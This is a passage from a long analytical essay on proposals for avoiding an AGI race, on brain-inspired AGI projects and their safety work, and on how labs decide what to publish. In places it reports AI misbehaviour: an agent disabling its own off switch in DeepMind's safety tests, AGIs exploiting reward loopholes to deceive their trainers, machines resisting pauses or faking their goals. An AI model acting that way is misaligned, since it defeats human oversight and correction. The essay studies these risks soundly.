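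Aldana makes a mistake about the situation he most hopes for, the Stag Hunt. In a Stag Hunt, both sides do best if they cooperate, but a side that expects the other to cheat should cheat too. Aldana ranks the outcomes correctly but says that cooperating is always the best strategy, and the numbers in his example make it so. In a real Stag Hunt, two governments that both wanted an agreement could still fail to keep one because they didn't trust each other, so they would need inspections as well as a shared fear of disaster.

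### Making it expensive to cheat

Gordon Worley, one of the runners-up, proposed that the industry regulate itself, as doctors and lawyers in the United States do through professional bodies. In his example, two companies each spend $1 trillion to develop AGI, and the market for it is worth $4 trillion. The company that finishes first makes a $3 trillion profit, and the other loses its $1 trillion. If they finish together, each makes a $1 trillion profit.

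The companies could agree to finish together and take their time over safety. But each would be $2 trillion better off secretly racing, whether or not the other kept the agreement. Worley concludes in *Avoiding AGI races through self-regulation* that cheating would have to cost a company more than $2 trillion. His proposed body would inspect its members, fine them under contract, turn the public against cheats and shut down any AGI that a company built in secret.

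In Worley's example, the companies make the same amount of money whether both race or both cooperate, so they gain nothing by cooperating, and the rest of humanity would bear most of the harm from a disaster. This makes voluntary regulation implausible, because a company has little reason to join a body that can fine it $2 trillion, or to stay in one when it is about to win. Worley recognises part of this difficulty, and thinks governments might have to enforce some of the penalties and the United Nations or a similar organisation might have to deal with armies that joined the race.

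The screenwriter Morris Stuttard and his co-author Anastasia Slabukho proposed an AI Engineers' Guild, which could pressure companies through their staff, since even the richest company needs engineers. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) later made a similar case for licensing AI engineers. Neither a guild nor a licence would have much influence if a company could hire enough engineers elsewhere, or if AI could do most of the engineering work. The remaining runner-up, the business consultant David Klimek, submitted a framework for managing the risks of AGI.

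### What came of the contest

Five of the prize winners discussed their ideas that August at the Human-Level AI Conference in Prague, in a session that included people from the United Nations, the chipmaker Nvidia and DARPA, the American military research agency. Yampolskiy also invited the winners to submit papers to a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*. Turchin and colleagues published theirs there in 2019, and Worley wrote his up for the same issue. *Solving the AI Race* (Schmidt, 2018) uses the contest's title and the journal's format, so Schmidt may have been another entrant.

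The contest helped bring these papers to a wider audience, but it may not have prompted all of them. Aldana, for example, wrote his for a Yale seminar, and a student journal there published it in an issue devoted to another prize. The results drew little interest on LessWrong, a website where many people discuss AI risk. Worley's (2018) list of the winners there, *Solving the AI Race Finalists*, received no comments. There is no public sign that a government or an AI company adopted any of the proposals.

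GoodAI stayed involved for a while, publishing its safety roadmap in September 2018. Its chief operating officer, Olga Afanasjeva, also co-wrote the white paper *Artificial General Intelligence* (Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2020) with Armstrong, Yampolskiy and others. The paper came out of a 2018 meeting on coordination between great powers. Rosa had said that the next round of the contest would probably set measurable targets and test how robust the solutions were, but GoodAI's results page lists only the first two rounds. If there were no others, the company paid out $22,000 in prize money, less than 0.5% of the $5 million.

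### The proposals beside the race of 2026

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to the safest row of the table, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which methods would work. That has changed, because companies now publish benchmark scores with new models, so each has a fair idea of how far ahead or behind it is. If the paper's model is right, a company with a small lead that everyone can see can take few precautions without losing that lead.

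The number of competitors has changed too. An article from the World Economic Forum (2019) said that very few groups, if any, were trying to build a super-AI. It therefore recommended using taxes and government contracts to make competition less intense, and gave less priority to reducing the number of groups. Several of the world's richest companies now say they are trying to build AGI.

So far, though, no company has taken all the rewards. OpenAI's president believes the company has already reached AGI, yet its rivals are still competing with it. This looks more like another scenario discussed at the Tokyo workshop, in which several developers advance at a similar pace. Worley's example, in which the second company earns nothing, may therefore exaggerate the reward for being first. It could still prove right if one company's AI begins to improve itself much faster than the others.

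Slowing AI down is also a more prominent idea now than when Turchin and colleagues wrote about it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group accepts that people can't prevent superintelligence, but thinks they can slow it down enough to prepare. A delay is milder than a permanent ban, but it would still require dealing with anyone who refused to slow down.

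Experts still disagree about whether countries should race at all. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author take the opposite view, arguing that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives. Persuading governments of this would change the beliefs that matter most in Aldana's theory. RAND, an American research institute, has published a mathematical model of a similar choice, in which countries weigh the advantage of being first against the danger. Aldana's way of describing the problem has therefore lasted better than the contest's detailed remedies, though RAND may well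 have arrived at it independently.

### Can a competitor run such a contest?

GoodAI was trying to build AGI, so it had an interest in how other developers responded to the race. The two-team example shows how one developer could gain from another's caution. When Red and Blue both choose a safety level of 0.5, each has an even chance of winning. If Red persuades Blue to adopt total safety but stays at 0.5, Red's chance of winning rises to 87.5 per cent. The risk of disaster falls only from 50 to about 44 per cent, because the less careful team now usually wins.

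There is no evidence that GoodAI meant to do this or that it influenced the judging unfairly. It was a small company, so making larger rivals more careful would probably not have won it the race. Four of the five judges were outsiders, and they gave a top prize to Athimoolam, who was also trying to build AGI. A developer may also understand better than an academic what would persuade other developers to cooperate. GoodAI's advisory board for the Challenge included people from Facebook, Microsoft and Tencent (Danaylov, 2018, *GoodAI launches “Solving the AI Race” round of the General AI Challenge*). An independent charity might have found them harder to recruit.

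GoodAI still had a lot of control over the result. Its staff chose which of the 59 entries the judges saw, its chief executive was one of the judges, and its criteria favoured ideas that developers would accept. It could easily have reduced doubts about its influence by letting outsiders choose the shortlist and publishing every entry with its scores.

Rosa's own work is a more serious reason for doubt. According to the biography below his announcement of the winners, he was working every day on a general AI design based on recursive self-improvement. His company's Tokyo report had named recursive AGI as the kind most likely to set off a winner-takes-all race. GoodAI could have promised to let outsiders inspect this research, or to follow whichever winning proposal suited a company of its size, but there is no public sign that it did either.

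## Other brain-inspired and general-AI projects that took on safety work

Hiroshi Yamakawa directed a laboratory in Tokyo that helped GoodAI with its General AI Challenge. He was trying to build general AI modeled on the layout of the brain, and he already thought such AI might contribute to human extinction. He also chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI), a non-profit he co-founded in 2015 to promote the same approach.

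The laboratory belonged to Dwango, an internet company that runs a Japanese video site. Dwango's chairman had been organising matches between computer programs and professional players of shogi, or Japanese chess, according to the Future of Life Institute's interview with Yamakawa, *Full Transcript* (2017). The chairman noticed that the programs were getting harder to beat, and in 2014 he opened the AI laboratory as a long-term investment. The laboratory supported WBAI and also built AI. Yamakawa was its director until March 2019, according to his profile page, *Hiroshi Yamakawa*.

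### Building from a map of the whole brain

WBAI wants to copy the arrangement of the entire brain, whereas George concentrates on the cortex. It would use a separate piece of software for each part of the brain and connect the pieces as the brain does. Few people know enough about both neuroscience and programming to do this alone, so *The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) divides the work between neuroscience experts, who draw up a reference design, and programmers, who build from it. Dwango and a Japanese government research grant supported this work.

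The reference design has two layers: a wiring map that shows which groups of neurons send signals to which others, and a diagram that proposes what each group does. For example, the wiring map shows a group of neurons in the striatum receiving dopamine from another group. The diagram proposes that the striatal group estimates the value of possible actions, and that the dopamine signals how much better or worse things went than expected. A programmer could write software from the diagram without knowing any brain chemistry.

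Drawing the second layer is difficult because neuroscientists know how only a few brain regions work. They usually look for activity that matches something outside the brain, such as cells that fire when a rat is in a certain place, but in most of the brain the activity is too mixed for this. Yamakawa instead guesses what each region does from the brain's wiring, because anatomists have at least a rough map of nearly all of it, if data from rodents count.

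His method has three steps:

1. Choose a region, collect what anatomists know about its wiring, and decide what job the region does as a whole.
2. List as many ways as possible of dividing that job into smaller ones that fit the wiring.
3. Reject any division that conflicts with findings from fields such as neuroscience, psychology and evolution.

Several contradictory diagrams may survive, and WBAI plans to keep each one until there is evidence against it. Researchers first used the method to find the circuits that let an animal track its position by adding up its own movements.

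WBAI's official goal in 2017 was to achieve AGI by around 2030. Yamakawa's roadmap has four milestones, none of which is a safety condition: a wiring map of almost the whole brain, a diagram of its functions, software that combines them, and then a search for AGI using that software.

### Would a copy of the brain share human values?

Yamakawa originally argued that AI modelled on the human brain would be safer because people could more easily give it human values and behaviour. His example was an AI that looks after children, which would need to understand their feelings.

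This is a stronger argument for WBAI's plan than for George's. A copy of the whole brain would include the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes thinks innate drives come from, while an artificial cortex would not. But WBAI would have to copy those parts accurately, and its published work has mostly been about other things. The brainstem project that Yamakawa mentions is about eye movements.

Even an accurate copy of a human brain might be dangerous. Arakawa (2019), who worked at WBAI, warned in slides that some humans are "really bad" and that people can become mentally ill. He hoped that simulating these problems would show how to control them in AI. This could help, but researchers would first have to build a machine that might have the same problems.

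Yamakawa proposes four checks on the software. Researchers would compare its structure with the wiring map, its parts with the diagram of functions, and its activity with the brain's, and would measure its overall performance. These checks would show whether the software was brain-like and capable, but not whether it was kind, since a perfect copy of a cruel person's brain could pass all four.

In 2017, Yamakawa thought AI might go from matching one person to matching all of humanity in days or months, because it could do AI research around the clock. That might leave little time to correct a mistake. He said it was not at all too early to work on safety, and at a government forum in Tokyo that March, he had suggested a network kill switch.

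### Japan's AI Alignment Network

Much of Yamakawa's later safety work has gone through the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), an organisation separate from WBAI. *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (Takahashi, 2024) lists Koichi Takahashi as ALIGN's chair and Yamakawa as a director. Takahashi also belongs to WBAI. The two organisations are linked mainly by the people they share, and there is no sign that one funder pays for both.

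ALIGN's main purpose is to establish alignment research in Japan, where the field barely existed. Takahashi reported that Japanese researchers had only a minor presence in alignment and that the country had paid relatively little attention to long-term risks. By June 2024, ALIGN had held webinars and study groups and run a contest for scenarios of a future with superintelligence, and it was about to start an introductory alignment course in Japanese. Its online workspace had about 100 active members, many of them volunteers.

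Its research included a way to detect when a transformer discovers structure in its training data, and a mathematical study of whether humans and AIs could coexist stably. The coexistence study is closer to Yamakawa's interests.

### Yamakawa's society of digital life

Yamakawa set out his most developed theory in *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, a July 2024 LessWrong post. He expects self-sustaining societies of AIs to appear within several decades to a few hundred years, with weapons at least as dangerous as today's. He asks how these societies could avoid destroying themselves.

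Yamakawa breaks the danger down into a hierarchy of 17 problems. The seven at the bottom are limits of biological life. He argues that digital life could overcome each of these limits, which would solve the larger problems above them.

One limit is that nobody can restart a dead animal, so an intelligent animal that wants anything has to stay alive and keep using resources. Its offspring do the same, and eventually they fight over what is left. A computer program can save its state, stop, and start again later, so a digital society could run only the individuals it needed and leave the rest dormant.

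Another limit is poor communication. Two countries that both want peace may still arm themselves because neither can be sure what the other intends. Yamakawa thinks digital minds could trust each other more easily because they could share memories and exchange large amounts of information quickly.

His "distributed goal management system" would put this into practice. All the machines share one common goal, the survival of their society. When a machine starts up, it works out smaller goals that suit its situation and serve the common one. It tells the others its goals and monitors theirs, and the machines settle conflicts by considering how much each goal contributes to the common goal.

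Suppose one machine runs a power station and needs river water for cooling, while another needs the same water for crops. If each acted only for itself, the stronger might take it all. In Yamakawa's system, they would work out which use did more for the society's survival. The first machine wouldn't need to defend the river by force as long as it was convinced that all the others had acceptable goals.

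The system depends on that conviction being correct. Even over a fast connection, the second machine could claim to be growing crops while preparing to seize the power station. The others would need a reliable way to identify its real goals, and Simplex's researchers are still far from being able to do that even with today's models.

Dormancy is also only partly reassuring, because a machine in the middle of a task, like Russell's coffee robot, may resist a long pause even if it expects to wake up later. Yamakawa himself believes that intelligent machines will tend to pursue survival whatever goals people give them.

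The common goal is the survival of a digital society, and the largest gap is that nothing in the mechanism makes that society look after humans. Yamakawa claims only that a properly designed one could support them. Someone would still have to solve the alignment problem by making human welfare part of the common goal and keeping it there.

### Preparing for the failure of control

Yamakawa would probably accept much of this, because he doubts that people will solve alignment in time. He notes that a decade of discussion has produced no effective way to control an AI more intelligent than its makers. *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) therefore proposes a field that studies how humans could survive and live well alongside a superintelligence they can't control. *Life revolution scenario* (Yamakawa and Matsuo) goes further and proposes handing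 control of technology to a society of digital life.

In June 2025, Yamakawa published *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, which calls for humans and AIs to live together and protect each other's well-being. Its early signatories included Roman Yampolskiy, who had been a judge in GoodAI's contest. One reader objected that living as equals with a superintelligence would require solving alignment first, because an unaligned one would eventually do something catastrophic. Another replied that the manifesto was also meant for cases where a superintelligence is neither fully aligned nor fully hostile and people could still improve their position.

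Such cases may be possible, but the proposals for them are still vague. AI Alignment Network's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes several, including an "AI immune system" in which friendly AIs monitor and restrain rogue ones. Turchin and colleagues had already included this idea in their classification. The system needs some trustworthy AIs to begin with, and Yamakawa hopes that AIs can develop ethics favourable to humans by themselves, with some guidance.

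AI Alignment Network's *Greetings on the Establishment of “Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter”* (2026) announced a new group for this work within ALIGN on 1 January 2026, with Yamakawa as its chair. WBAI continues alongside it. In April, *WBAI Incentive Award 2026* (Yamakawa, 2026) invited nominations for a prize of 50,000 yen, a few hundred dollars, for contributions to brain-inspired AGI.

Yamakawa leads an effort to speed up AGI while preparing for people to lose control of it. Unlike Byrnes, he can influence both AGI development and safety work, but he hasn't delayed either one for the other.

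### DeepMind's safety team

DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, is a much larger company whose builders and safety researchers are more closely connected. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist, and Yamakawa describes its early approach as deep learning and reinforcement learning that drew on the brain at a fairly abstract level. For example, its researchers might borrow the idea that animals replay memories without trying to copy the circuits responsible. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and has funded both its AI development and its safety work since.

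DeepMind showed the strongest of the four degrees of commitment by employing its own safety researchers. In 2017 they published a set of tests to check whether an agent would behave safely when its reward left something out. The tests took place in small grid worlds much like Obelisk's later one. In one test, an agent could reach its goal more reliably by disabling its own off switch. Two of the leading learning agents of the time did poorly on the tests overall. DeepMind was doing alignment research on the kind of agent it was building, and neither Astera nor GoodAI is known to have done the same.

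In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. Google DeepMind now makes Gemini, a family of commercial models based much more on transformers than on neuroscience. Its safety research has become more relevant to products that people use, but the researchers also work for a business with strong competitors.

In 2024 the company adopted a policy of testing its models for dangerous abilities and planning extra protections when a model nears certain thresholds. The policy gives safety tests a formal role in decisions about models, and Astera has published nothing comparable. But the company chose the thresholds and can change them, so the safety team's influence still depends on Google's management.

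### OpenCog and the Singularity Institute

OpenCog began with the opposite arrangement, in which a safety organisation paid the developers. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was one of the first organisations to treat advanced AI as a threat to humanity. OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, a wiki page from early 2009, lists the institute as a founding sponsor and major funder. In January 2008 the institute began paying for one full-time engineer, Gustavo Gama, and one part-time developer, Joel Pitt.

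OpenCog was less brain-like than the other projects. It gave programmers a shared store of knowledge and a way to run different reasoning and learning programs on it. For example, one program might work out the grammar of a sentence and another might draw conclusions from the sentence. The project aimed to speed up the development of beneficial AGI, and its stated goals included tools and protocols for AGI safety.

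The other founding sponsor, Ben Goertzel's software company Novamente, mainly contributed staff. Goertzel was also the institute's Director of Research, and Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel* describes him as responsible for directing its research division. The institute could in principle have stopped paying if it disliked what OpenCog was building, but Goertzel was also one of the main builders, so he would have had to judge his own project.

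Goertzel also disagreed with the institute's best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, about how hard it is to make AGI safe. The 2020 survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute describes both positions. Yudkowsky thought that even a small mistake in an AGI's goals could be catastrophic, which was also his institute's central concern. Goertzel and Pitt argued in 2012 that developers could train an AGI to have safe goals and that the process wasn't unusually fragile. One of them was among the two developers Yudkowsky's institute had funded.

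Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagree about what happens to small errors in an AGI's values. Later lessons may correct these errors if the AGI learns like a child with imperfect but well-meaning parents. But if it looks for loopholes in its reward, as Byrnes expects, more lessons of the same kind could make it better at deceiving its trainers. Goertzel's view allows developers to build an AGI first and improve its values as they go, while Yudkowsky's requires them to do much of the safety work beforehand.

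The association faded within a few years. Goertzel gave up the research post but remained an adviser for a time, while the institute concentrated on theory. Someone at the institute later called his appointment a mistake. They suggested that OpenCog had partly been a response to people who wouldn't support an organisation that wrote no code, and complained that it had not won them over. The partnership probably ended mainly because of the disagreement over safety, since the institute had little to gain from speeding up a kind of AI it considered dangerous.

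### The three cases compared

| | Who paid | Who did the safety work | What it produced | Could it affect the building? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WBAI** | Dwango and a government grant, for the brain architecture work | Yamakawa and colleagues, later mostly through ALIGN | Theories of living with superintelligence, study groups and a course | Yes, through Yamakawa, but no formal rule requires it |
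| **DeepMind** | Google, from 2014 | Its own safety team | Tests of agents and models, and other alignment research | Yes, through company policy, but management decides |
| **OpenCog** | The Singularity Institute, Novamente and Google's student programme | The institute, whose research director was also a builder | Plans for safety tools, and a lasting disagreement about how hard safety is | The institute could withdraw its money |

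In all three cases, the people responsible for building AGI, or their employer, kept most of the control over how much safety concerns would affect it. The same is true of Astera and GoodAI. Astera is unusual in paying researchers such as Byrnes for years without directing their work, and GoodAI in offering strangers thousands of dollars for ideas about the AI race. More often, the same person promotes both AGI and its safety, as Yamakawa, Goertzel and Rosa did. Safety concerns then reach the builders easily, but nobody independent is there to object when the two aims conflict.

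## What these projects publish and what they hold back

People who work on both AGI and its safety are likely to discover something that helps with both, and then have to decide whether to publish it. Safety researchers use the term "infohazard" for true information that could cause harm if published. In brain-like AI, the usual fear is that a discovery would let someone build AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe.

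To check how a project handles infohazards, outsiders need to know which results require a decision about publication, who makes it, what test that person applies, and what the public can see afterwards. The default also matters, because researchers write far more code and notes than anyone will review, and open projects publish the unreviewed work while secretive ones keep it private.

### Astera's promises since 2025

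Astera called openness and sharing a pillar of its philosophy in *AGI Program*, its 2025 web page about Obelisk. It also promised to consider the safety implications before releasing source code or publishing results.

When McCaleb announced George's appointment in February 2026, he mentioned only the first half of this. He wrote that the new work would follow Astera's commitment to open science, because AGI would progress better if people across the field worked on it "than by locking insights away". He was arguing that openness will bring AGI sooner. McCaleb expects brain-inspired systems to be easier to align, so he may think faster progress on them is also safer. Byrnes, who would prefer AGI to arrive later, could accept McCaleb's premise and conclude that researchers should publish less.

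By July, Astera was again saying on its AI Safety page that openness was a pillar and that it took the risks extremely seriously. It added that scientific progress should benefit everyone. But its promise about releases had become slightly weaker. In 2025 Astera said it would weigh safety "before releasing source code or publishing results", and that it assessed risks in order to avoid danger. It now says that it evaluates "the implications of releasing code or publishing results", which doesn't strictly commit it to finishing the evaluation before release. The change may only be stylistic.

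Astera also took safety out of its description of the AI work. In April, Astera introduced its Neuro-AI team by mentioning the obstacles on the path to "safe and successful AGI". By July it had dropped that phrase and wrote about efficient, elegant intelligence and a division that operates "nimbly like a startup". The page doesn't mention any review before release, which Astera promises on a separate safety page.

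Astera has had official policies of both openness and caution since 2025, but in these statements it doesn't name a reviewer or describe a result that would be too dangerous to release. The builders have also always been free not to publish. If they say nothing about a project for two years, outsiders can't tell whether it failed, nobody had time to write it up, or it worked so well that someone decided to keep it secret. Astera could reduce this doubt by announcing each year how many results it had withheld for safety reasons, without describing them.

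### Richardson's answer to Helm-Burger

In an online dispute, Nathan Helm-Burger, one of the few other people Byrnes credits with bringing neuroscience to AGI safety, criticised Astera for not being interested in securing its code or models against malicious actors. Andrew Keenan Richardson, a machine learning researcher at Astera, replied that this was a bad misrepresentation of his views. The two had discussed the subject for about five minutes at the end of a technical interview. Richardson's reply is undated, but it mentions that Byrnes worked at Astera, so he wrote it in August 2022 or later.

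Richardson confirmed that Astera published open-source code on GitHub and said it was considering moving to closed source at some point because of safety concerns. He denied that Astera was uninterested in security, but agreed that it wasn't working on the safeguards Helm-Burger had suggested. He said Byrnes was working on alignment at Astera. In Richardson's view, researchers need to tailor alignment to the particular AI model.

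Helm-Burger and Richardson agreed on the most important facts, that the code was public and that nobody was building the proposed safeguards. Their five-minute conversation is weak evidence about the institute's attitude, though, and Helm-Burger may well have been unfair to Richardson. Byrnes's presence doesn't settle the question of attitude either, since he has no known authority over what the builders release.

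Helm-Burger's underlying concern seems to be better algorithms. In another discussion, he appears to have opposed publishing any advance that drastically cut the computing power an AI needs or greatly improved its ability to plan on its own over long periods. He thought AI's weaknesses in these areas were preventing many bad outcomes. Planning was one of Obelisk's three research problems, so a breakthrough there would have been the kind of result he wanted kept secret.

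Richardson could reply that Obelisk had no such breakthrough to protect, and the modest results of the zombie experiment support that claim. Open code is fairly safe while the agents are weak. But it is hard to know when to stop publishing, and nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded. "At some point in the future" is reasonable in one researcher's forum post, but an institute that meant to close its code in time would need to decide beforehand which agent abilities should lead it to do so. There is no public sign that Astera has decided this, or that it ever made the move Richardson described.

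### Byrnes's line between learning and reward

Byrnes has a more definite test for his own work. Around the end of 2022, a reader asked whether he would publish everything he discovered about social instincts, or whether some of it might make AI more socially capable or increase the risk of suffering on an enormous scale, which safety researchers call an s-risk.

Byrnes replied that he considers questions about how the brain's learning algorithm works highly relevant to capabilities. These include what form the brain's model of the world takes, how the brain updates that model and judges the value of a plan, and how its networks fit together. He thinks the question of what the brain's reward function is mostly isn't relevant, because someone could build a powerful AGI with or without the drives behind compassion.

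He didn't expect his research to help machines manipulate people. An intelligent machine could learn how people work and use that knowledge on them without sharing their instincts, just as someone can learn how a car engine works and then control it skilfully. Social instincts would change the goals it used that knowledge for.

He allowed for two exceptions. Curiosity is part of the reward function but probably makes an AGI more capable. Social instincts might prove too complicated to explain without describing the learning algorithm in detail. He thought this unlikely, but said that if it happened he would publish as much as he safely could.

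The reader also feared that someone might take Byrnes's published reward function, assume it was all they needed, and build a machine whose concern for people was badly distorted. The reader called the result "super-hell", but admitted that this was an exaggeration. A machine with half of human compassion might keep people alive and miserable, which a machine that cared nothing for them would have no particular reason to do, though it might kill them.

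Byrnes expects that if nobody works out how social instincts function, programmers will try obvious things that give an AGI's motives a vague and distorted relation to human values. For example, a company might reward its AGI whenever customers smile. Many people instead expect an AGI with random goals, such as filling the world with paperclips. If distorted motives are coming anyway, Byrnes would rather programmers had better tools for controlling the distortion.

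This is a good reply if his forecast is right. If programmers would otherwise build machines that are indifferent to people, a half-understood theory of compassion could add a new danger. Byrnes acknowledged that the considerations are hard to measure and that reasonable people disagree about how they balance out. Rather than publish his rough notes on them, he offered to email them to interested readers, and the first reader asked for a copy.

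Byrnes's two answers also conflict if compassion can't be explained without the learning algorithm. He would then publish the reward and leave out some of the learning, which would give other people an incomplete design, and the reader was afraid of someone building a machine from one.

By 2024 Byrnes had a theory, and he published it online with its wiring diagram. It covers some learning circuits as well as the drives, which goes slightly past the limit he set for himself. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he also names model-based reinforcement learning as the type of algorithm he thinks the brain uses. In practice, the sensitive part seems to be the detail an engineer would need to build that algorithm.

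Byrnes is the only person known to apply this test to his work. He has published many essays on motivation, but there are a few notable omissions, such as his full case against language models. Leaving that out is consistent with the test, since a precise account of what those models lack would help anyone trying to improve them.

### The theories Herd kept back

This choice was harder for Herd because his earlier research covered the part of the brain that Byrnes treats as sensitive, down to the molecular mechanisms by which neurons learn. As he became more worried about how people might use this research to build AGI, he grew reluctant to publish his full theories in case they sped up AI.

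He kept publishing scientific papers, so he must have been choosing what to include. No editor or employer is known to have asked him to leave anything out. Holding back full theories can harm an academic's career, which depends on publications, and it prevents other scientists from finding mistakes in the theories.

Herd now writes openly about how developers could turn language models into AGI, which looks just as sensitive. He believes ideas from cognitive neuroscience might well be enough. Part of the case for publishing is that developers were already trying, and people who want to make such systems safe need to know what those systems will look like. Herd would stop all work on AGI if he could, but he doesn't see how to get the rest of humanity to agree, so he studies the kind people are building.

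He is more cautious about building than about writing. He increasingly suspects that safety researchers should help develop such agents, but he hasn't started because too few people have criticised his ideas carefully enough for him to rule out wishful thinking. Keeping his ideas about language models secret would have made that criticism much harder to get.

### Openness at GoodAI and the Thousand Brains Project

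GoodAI has generally published its work by default and seldom discussed reasons to hold it back. Everyone who entered its contests gave it permission to post their work online for others to learn from or build on. The results page for the gradual learning round has papers by three of the four finalists and code by two. That round was about making AI learn more efficiently, a topic Byrnes would consider sensitive, though the agents were still weak.

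GoodAI also released its Long-Term Memory Benchmark, a set of tests for agents built on language models. It measures whether an agent can keep learning over many conversations without losing facts and skills, and whether it can relearn things. In October 2025, Rosa explained that GoodAI wanted other developers to use the benchmark and contribute to it, and that the company "would gain nothing by keeping it closed-source".

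A test of this kind could help safety by showing that an agent had forgotten an instruction. But GoodAI also released the code of some of its own agents with long-term memory, and Rosa knew of developers who were already using it to make their agents learn better. This is unusually clear evidence that a release spread capabilities. In his explanation, Rosa judged secrecy by whether it would benefit GoodAI, and he didn't mention Herd's worry that such memory could change an agent's goals.

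The Thousand Brains Project, which Hawkins set up, gives a safety argument for openness. In the forum thread *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, the project says it releases all the source code and training data for its AI system, Monty, so that others can reproduce it in full. It also publishes its research meetings, well before Monty can do what the researchers are discussing. It hopes that this will give policymakers a head start, and that more safety researchers will contribute as Monty becomes more capable.

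The argument is strongest if a brain-like AI becomes dangerous slowly and visibly, because policymakers could then watch the meetings, see a problem coming and prepare for it. If Byrnes is right that hardly anyone will pay attention until it is nearly too late, other builders will make the most use of the head start.

The project also points out that Monty, unlike large language models, doesn't need a prohibitive amount of money or computing power. That makes it much easier for a university to check the project's work, but it would also make a dangerous version just as easy for anyone else to run.

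### Secrecy at MIRI and Conjecture

Unlike open projects, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had paid for OpenCog's programmers when it was still the Singularity Institute, chose to keep most results private by default. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), MIRI would usually release a result because it expected a specific safety benefit from doing so.

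MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how intelligent systems work, and in its *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), Soares worried that this could produce insights useful for building AI. He also thought researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to worry about the consequences of publishing each new idea. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) confirms that the secrecy policy covered its research overall. It also reports three new research staff since the 2017 fundraiser and predicts six to eight hires by the end of 2019, so secrecy didn't immediately deter recruits.

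Opinions of MIRI's secrecy by default were mixed but fairly friendly at the time. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Its policy director, Jack Clark, told Axios that MIRI's step was useful, if only because others could learn from the consequences. In *On MIRI's new research directions*, a commenter called secrecy by default quite sensible for an organisation focused on research, but a very bad way to reach the public or build a field of alignment researchers.

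Outsiders have learned less from the consequences of MIRI's secrecy than Clark might have hoped. MIRI's leaders came to believe that their alignment research had failed, and *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* describes the organisation's turn to policy and public outreach. The research may have failed because the problem was too hard. Secrecy could also have contributed by keeping away people who would have spotted a dead end, but outsiders can't examine the unpublished work to find out. The commenter had expected secrecy to damage the kind of work that became MIRI's new priority.

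Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, adopted an infohazard policy in 2022. It classifies information as secret (for named individuals), private (for particular groups) or public. This is more fine-grained than MIRI's default, because a researcher can discuss an idea with a few people who need it without sharing it with the whole company.

Conjecture's co-founder Connor Leahy had previously led EleutherAI, a volunteer group known for releasing language models openly. He wrote that EleutherAI had delayed releasing some discoveries, never released others, and avoided releasing anything that would advance the most capable AI. He described Conjecture as stricter still, with security that volunteers couldn't have managed. Many organisations, including some known for openness, fall somewhere between publishing everything and MIRI's policy of nondisclosure by default.

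Conjecture raised about $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors, and released a transcription product called Verbalize in early 2023. Outside critics thought it was easy to use but no more powerful than open-source programs such as Whisper. No public record shows how often the company reclassified a result, or whether the policy ever prevented any harm. A company that sells products also has business reasons for secrecy, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it withheld a given result to prevent harm or to protect its investors.

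### Four invented results

The four hypothetical discoveries below show how these rules differ. The last column is based on Rosa's reason for releasing the memory benchmark, which GoodAI might not apply to everything.

| Invented result | Byrnes's rule | MIRI's 2018 default | Thousand Brains Project's practice | Rosa's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cortical learning rule | Hold back | Hold back | Publish | Probably hold back |
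| A compassion reward | Publish | Probably publish | Publish | Publish |
| A curiosity reward | Unclear | Probably hold back | Publish | Depends on its commercial value |
| A tool for reading a network's beliefs | Unclear | Probably publish | Publish | Depends on its commercial value |

It is unclear which results Astera would publish. Its commitment to openness favours publishing each one, but its promise of caution might favour withholding any of them, and it has given the public no way to tell which takes priority.

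Suppose a team works out how a patch of cortex adjusts its connections, and an agent using the same learning rule needs only a hundredth of the usual data. Byrnes and Herd would both want the rule kept secret. Rosa might too, but because a company could make a lot of money from such an agent. He could sell products that used the rule without publishing it, but competitors would then know that learning from so little data was possible.

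One group's silence wouldn't protect the secret for long if others were close behind. Suppose five groups discover the rule separately, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If one of the five publishes everything on principle, as the Thousand Brains Project does, the chance that the rule gets published is close to 100 per cent. Withholding it could still gain some months before the next group finds it, and those might matter if alignment researchers use them well. But withholding would be far more effective if the groups decided on it together. George's team is looking for something very like this rule, so this is the case where Astera most needs to settle its policy in advance.

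Suppose a researcher writes a compassion reward, a short program that rewards an agent when the people around it feel well and penalises it when they suffer. This is the easiest case because MIRI's staff could name a specific benefit to safety, Byrnes wouldn't expect the program to make an AGI more capable, and Rosa would see little profit in hiding it.

The agreement depends on the program being complete. If the program works only when a learning circuit switches off at the right moments, the researcher must also publish part of the learning algorithm or risk someone building the half-copied machine that Byrnes's reader feared. It might be better to show the whole design to a few alignment teams first, much as Byrnes offered his notes by email.

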